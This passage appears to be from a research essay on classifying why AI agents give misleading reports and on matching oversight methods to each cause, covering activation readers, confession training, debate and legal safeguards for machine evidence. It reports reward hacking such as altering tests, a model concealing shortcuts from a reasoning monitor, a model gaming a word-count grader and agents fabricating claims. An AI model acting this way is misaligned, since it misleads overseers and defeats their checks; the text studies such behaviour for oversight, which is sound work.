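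Reading a model's activations does not avoid the problem if the reading is itself testimony. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one copy of a model describes activations in English, another tries to rebuild them from the description, and training rewards an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild a state and still be wrong about what the state does. They compare such a description to a witness's description that lets the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but does not establish what the suspect did.

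In their example, the description of a state has two parts: it responds to words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. They note that Anthropic's researchers confirmed their own main findings by other methods, such as altering the activations and watching the output. For models suspected of deception, though, there may be no independent way to check the description.

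Šekrst and Geld therefore ask for a check the description could not have influenced, a separate record of which claims have passed it, and stricter standards where a mistake would do more harm. An incident report could follow this advice by putting "the agent did not open three files" in one column, with the log as proof, and "the agent wanted to finish quickly" in another, as a hypothesis.

### What is left without belief

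Even if the critic is right that no model believes anything, three of the four errors and the added category of reasoning errors still apply almost unchanged. This is because an investigator can restate them as patterns in a model's answers.

| Error | What an investigator can still establish |
|---|---|
| Perception | The fact was in the input, and repeated answers to a plain question get it wrong |
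| Memory | The fact was not in the input, and repeated answers get it wrong or disagree |
| Reasoning | Repeated answers get each premise right and the conclusion wrong |
| Narration | Repeated answers are right, but the original wording misled readers whatever the incentive |
| Sincerity | Repeated answers are right, and misleading statements become more common when an incentive favours them |

If models have no beliefs, the sincerity category is affected most, because we can no longer accuse a model of lying or distinguish an incentive that changes what it says from one that changes what it believes. The incentive's effect can still be measured, and a developer can still reduce it by changing the reward or the instructions. Roth's falsehood by design would still apply to the people who set the incentive, since nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

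Even this reduced scheme is hard to apply to a model whose answers change whenever a question is reworded. OLMo 2 has no settled answer about its own consciousness, so there is nothing for a statement on the subject to match or contradict. But that finding covers only one question and one small model. The same model might answer a question about a test log identically every time, so an investigator has to check whether its answers are stable on each disputed fact.

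## Whether each error needs its own oversight technique

An investigator who has worked out why an agent misreported a test log still has to choose a remedy. Telling the four errors apart is worthwhile if each responds only to its own remedy, but much of that effort is unnecessary if a general check, such as rerunning the tests, catches most misleading reports whatever their cause.

### Why a remedy may have to fit the cause

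Some remedies do nothing for errors they weren't designed to fix. A sharper photograph does not help if the model read the label correctly and lied about it, and a lie detector won't catch a model that honestly misremembers a warranty. Even general progress can leave one kind of error unfixed. On the MASK benchmark, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest.

The best evidence for matching techniques to errors comes from studies that tried one remedy on two kinds of error in the same models. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, for example, asking the models to be factual corrected far more of the errors on facts they knew than on facts they did not know. Since both kinds are memory errors, the comparison suggests that a developer sometimes needs to distinguish errors more finely than the four categories do. It does not show whether a remedy for memory errors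 would fail on perception, sincerity or narration errors.

Roth makes a similar argument about witnesses in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024). American courts test most witnesses at trial, mainly through cross-examination, but they impose earlier checks on eyewitness identifications, expert testimony and confessions. Some jurisdictions, for example, require the police to film confessions at the station. Roth explains that the faults in such testimony are mostly "cognitive, subconscious, or recurring", while questioning in court is better at exposing one-off insincerity. An eyewitness who honestly picked the wrong man, for instance, will pick him again under cross-examination.

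On this view, perception and memory errors call for testing in advance, and sincerity errors call for questioning. This division fits people better than language models, because training can give every copy of a model the same habit of claiming success. A model's insincerity may therefore recur as reliably as a misreading, and advance testing can expose it too.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can address the root cause of a bad trait. Two sincerity errors could come from different pressures, such as a reward for pleasing users and a reward for finishing tasks. An investigator who saw the heading "sincerity error" would know to look for an incentive, but the developer would still have to find out which one to change.

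### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

A Google training run shows the risk of aiming a technique badly. During reinforcement learning, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, such as changing a test so that it passes. Researchers can often spot this behavior, called reward hacking, because the model discusses the shortcut in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

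According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

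The first figure could be misleading on its own, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, like the features that accompany them. The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour had got worse.

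Google also examined a comparable run in which whatever scored the model could no longer see its reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison resembles the incentive test, because the model grew more silent about hacking only when mentioning it could be penalized. The extra silence therefore looks like a sincerity error that the penalty created.

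The evidence is limited because Google analysed a small run outside any production model, and a single comparison run can differ in ways that nobody intended. The words and solution features are also indirect measures of what the model did. The run did not test the four-way scheme either, because nobody tried a remedy for one of the four errors on another. It still gives good reason to think that penalising a model for admitting a fault can remove the admission without fixing the fault.

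That matters for sorting because written reasoning is some of the best evidence of insincerity, as it was with o3-mini. A developer who penalises what a model writes in its reasoning may no longer be able to tell a lie from a mistake. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google avoids such penalties.

A model's reasoning can be a poor guide even without a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, according to CoTControl, a benchmark that did not exist when Google released the model. An innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence when the model can more easily control its reasoning.

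### Checking the outcome

A general check compares a model's claim with the facts, regardless of how the model arrived at it. If an agent reports that all tests passed, someone runs the tests. Lemkin did not need to know whether Replit's agent was lying or ignorant about the rollback function, because he could try it. Kwon's agents stopped approving bad requests once they could look up Alice's clearance in a staff directory.

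These checks often take little effort and are usually more convincing than anything the model can add. But they have to test what the reader believed, not just the literal wording of the report. If an agent ran 40 of 200 tests and reported that all tests passed, rerunning those 40 would confirm the report and leave the reader still believing that all 200 had passed. Outcome checks are therefore weakest against narration errors, unless the person checking first works out what the reader took the claim to mean.

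Some claims have no outcome to check them against. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* discusses software that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Researchers can test how often the software wrongly links people to samples they did not contribute to, but they have no true value to compare its statistic with. The statistic could be wrong by a factor of ten without the tests revealing it. A model's estimate that one merger has a 70 per cent chance of success is similarly hard to check, although a reader could check many such estimates together.

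Using an outcome check as a training reward brings back the problem of shortcuts. As Transluce suggested of o3, a grader that checks only the final answer can encourage a model to guess or make things up.

### Cross-examination by another model

When nobody can check the outcome, another model may be able to challenge the answer. In a method called debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know less than either decides between them. Its proponents hope that exposing a flaw in an argument is easier than finding the right answer unaided. For example, if one model claims that every test passed, its opponent can quote the three log lines that record failures, and the judge has to read only those.

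The method should suit perception errors best, because the input contains a passage that can settle the dispute. With a memory error there may be nothing to quote, and two models that learned the same falsehood may both defend it or fail to notice it. An opponent can expose a narration error by pointing out what a report omits. With a sincerity error, an opponent can show that a claim is false, but not whether the first model believed it.

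In a study by Smith, Guo and colleagues, agents made false claims far more often when told to persuade a reviewer, even though they were also told not to fabricate anything. Debate also rewards persuasion, so it could produce sincerity errors while catching errors of other kinds. However, the agents faced a reviewer rather than an opponent, who might have exposed many of the false claims.

Pitre and colleagues found that models discussing a question in groups tended to agree too early, and that looking up evidence helped far more than adding participants. These findings favour giving debaters opposing sides from the start and requiring them to cite something the judge can check.

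### Training a model to confess

Google's penalty discouraged a model from mentioning its shortcuts, whereas OpenAI has tried to encourage such disclosure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

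A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and gain more by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line", except that the model is reporting itself.

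In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model's reasoning noted that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which OpenAI interprets as an attempt to trick the grader. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement. (A short program that counted the words would have caught this too.)

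On tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If a model broke its instructions in 20 of 100 cases, 4.4 missed confessions would mean it hid or overlooked 22 per cent of its violations.

OpenAI also tested an easily fooled grader by having a weak model score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, whose scores rose with the weak grader but fell with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100 per cent of its failures to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account with evidence is generally easier to produce than an invented story that will satisfy a judge.

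The explanation may not hold for more capable models, because it depends on the model being unable to predict which false statements the judge will accept. A confession that nothing went wrong can be as hard to verify as the original answer, so the judge may reward a convincing denial. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

Almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A model that reads 0.5 mg as 5 mg, or confidently recalls the wrong warranty, would presumably not know it had anything to confess. Confessions require no diagnosis beforehand, but they suit sincerity errors, and perhaps narration errors, much better than perception or memory errors.

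This makes a confession useful for sorting errors as well as detecting them. If a model that normally admits its faults keeps denying one that is clearly recorded in the log, an honest mistake becomes more likely. Unlike a check on written reasoning, the method also worked when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

A confession covers a single answer, while *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines what models report about their behaviour in general. Some of the models learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training examples, such as obvious lies. A narrow report paraphrases an example, such as a model's statement that it can describe the moon as made of cheese, while a broad report states "I give false information". An auditor who has already read the training data learns something new only from a broad report, and the study found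 that some reports do go beyond the data. Such a report could warn of sincerity errors before an incident, but would not help to explain a single misread invoice.

### Safeguards for machine witnesses

Lawyers have considered a similar range of checks for machine evidence. Roth's 2017 article proposes safeguards for each stage, from the design of the machine to the jury's verdict. These safeguards would expose different errors in a language model.

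Design protocols come first. One expert examined the software in the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester used in New Jersey, and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect a reading. Robust testing before use is the best way to find recurring faults, which in a language model would include many perception, memory and reasoning errors. But the test conditions have to be realistic. Developers often validate DNA software on good samples, while laboratories use it for the degraded mixtures that human analysts find too difficult. Similarly, a model's score on clear photographs is little evidence of how well it reads blurred ones.

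Roth would give the opposing side access to the machine before trial. A defence expert could then enter different assumptions and see how the result changed, which is the same method as changing one detail of a model's input or removing an incentive. Access can therefore help expose any of the four errors. Roth would also consider making the prosecution disclose the results of earlier runs. In the New York case *People v. Hillary*, the prosecutor tried different DNA programs until one linked the defendant to the sample. For a chatbot, a record of earlier runs would show whether a company had asked a question ten times and published the answer it liked, in which case the insincerity would be the company's.

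At trial, the opponent could impeach the machine, or attack its credibility. Inconsistent outputs would suggest a guess or an unstable reading, but comparing outputs would miss a fault that recurs identically. Evidence that the programmers had a motive to distort the results would suggest falsehood by design. Roth also suggests courts might one day let lawyers question a machine that can answer. She thinks an oath would add nothing, but questions could help with narration errors by clearing up ambiguities.

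Corroboration is the most general of these safeguards. A court might require matching results from a second machine before convicting anyone based on the first. In *Hillary*, two DNA programs gave conflicting results about the defendant, so such a rule would have ended the case before trial. The rule would not help if both machines had the same fault, as could happen with transcription models trained on Whisper's output.

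In *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, Welton (2024) objects to proposals that treat all machines alike. Welton discusses the case of Angelo Weeden, who was convicted of assault in Pennsylvania in 2019 after prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a program that detects gunfire from sound. On appeal, the court held that nobody could cross-examine the source of an automatic report. Welton argues that the court could have given Weeden the program's error rates. One police station in Massachusetts had reported that the program worked less than half the time.

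ShotSpotter's source code would probably have been less useful to Weeden, because the program learned much of its decision-making from data. But reading the code may have been exactly what was needed for PopStats, a DNA program that contained an error from 1999 until the FBI discovered it in 2015. For systems that learn from data, Welton generally prefers error rates, details of the training data and "tinkering", which means running the system on samples with known answers. The same reasoning applies to language models.

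Welton's approach matches the check to the kind of machine, so a lawyer can choose a check before knowing what went wrong. This helps a public defender who lacks the resources to try several. A company could also choose its tests before anything goes wrong. For instance, it might test whether an assistant that stores hearsay drops the hedges, and whether a model that reads labels misses decimal points.

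### The techniques compared

The table pairs the main techniques for language models with the four errors. A dash means that none of the studies described so far gives a result for that pairing, though others may have tested it. Debate is missing because the studies described so far did not measure it directly.

| Technique | Perception | Memory | Sincerity | Narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the task | Koenecke and colleagues caught invented sentences, but all 12 runs in Su and colleagues' example produced "Grito" | Kalai and colleagues cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds when models abstained on conflicting answers | – | – |
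| Supplying facts | Li and colleagues raised accuracy by at most 7 points for all but two systems | Kim and colleagues corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected | – | – |
| Adding an instruction | – | Simhi and colleagues corrected 9–51% of errors on known facts and at most 3.2% on unknown ones | Ren and colleagues raised two old models' honesty by 8.8 and 12.2 points | Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy made summaries worse |
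| Adjusting activations | Aparin and colleagues cut invented text on recordings without speech from 86.88% to 27.33% | *HACK* reports up to 22% fewer errors on known facts and under 8% fewer on unknown ones | Steering raised a Llama model's MASK honesty from 53.6% to 75.5–81.2% | – |
| Penalising written reasoning | – | – | Google saw unmentioned shortcuts rise from 11.2% to 36.4% | – |
| Training confessions | Likely to miss misreadings the model has not noticed | Likely to miss faulty recall the model has not noticed | OpenAI's model confessed nearly 100% of failures by the end of one experiment | – |
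| Consulting an outside record | – | Kwon's agents approved no bad requests when they could use a staff directory | – | – |

The two "likely" entries are inferences from OpenAI's account of the missed confessions, which did not separate perception from memory.

The same kind of technique can help with one error and worsen another. An instruction raised honesty in Ren and colleagues' models, but asking for accuracy increased overgeneralisation in summaries. We can't rank the techniques from these figures because the studies used different models and measures. Few of the studies tried one technique on two of the four errors, which a proper test of matching techniques to errors would require. The narration column has the fewest entries, although omissions and lost qualifications are common in everyday reports.

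### When sorting pays

Whether to sort errors before fixing them depends on how often the sorter is right. In an invented example, a matched remedy fixes 70 per cent of errors, a mismatched one fixes 20 per cent, and a general check fixes 50 per cent whatever the cause. If the sorter is right with probability p, the percentage of errors fixed is

70p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 50p

Suppose the right technique for an error's cause fixes 70 errors out of 100, the wrong one fixes 20, and a general check fixes 50. Sorting then beats the general check only if more than (50 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 60 per cent, of errors are sorted correctly. A sorter who is right 80 per cent of the time would fix 60 errors out of 100, ten more than the general check. Nobody seems to have measured how often people sort these errors correctly. Agreement between raters would not show this, because two people can agree on the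 wrong cause.

The threshold rises if the wrong remedy does damage, as Google's penalty did. If a mismatched remedy fixed no errors and created ten new ones for every hundred it was applied to, the sorter would have to be right more than (50 + 10)/(70 + 10), or 75 per cent, of the time.

A developer may also do well without sorting errors if one type is common enough. If 65 per cent of an agent's misleading reports were narration errors, treating every misleading report as a narration error would fix 52.5 per cent of them. A sorter would have to be right more than 65 per cent of the time to improve on that.

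The tests also cost money. Suppose fixing an error is worth £100 and sorting one costs £15 in reruns and staff time. For 100 errors, a sorter who is right 80 per cent of the time fixes ten more than the general check. Those extra fixes are worth £1,000, but sorting all 100 errors costs £1,500, a net loss of £500.

Using the general check first and sorting only the remaining errors is cheaper. The check fixes 50 of the 100 errors, and sorting the other 50 costs £750. If the same success rates applied, the matched remedies would fix another 30, worth £3,000. The 50 errors left after the check would probably be harder to fix, since the check failed on them, but fixing just eight would cover the cost of sorting.

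Whether a failure recurs affects the calculation most. Suppose an agent misreports the same kind of log 1,000 times a month, always for the same reason. Investigating ten reports costs £150, and the diagnosis applies to all 1,000. The developer can also test the remedy on 20 reports before applying it to the rest. A matched remedy should fix about 14 of the 20 and a mismatched one about four, so a wrong diagnosis would soon be obvious. If the sorter was right 80 per cent of the time and the developer switched to the general check after a wrong diagnosis, they would correct about 660 reports per 1,000 on average, compared with 500 using the general check alone.
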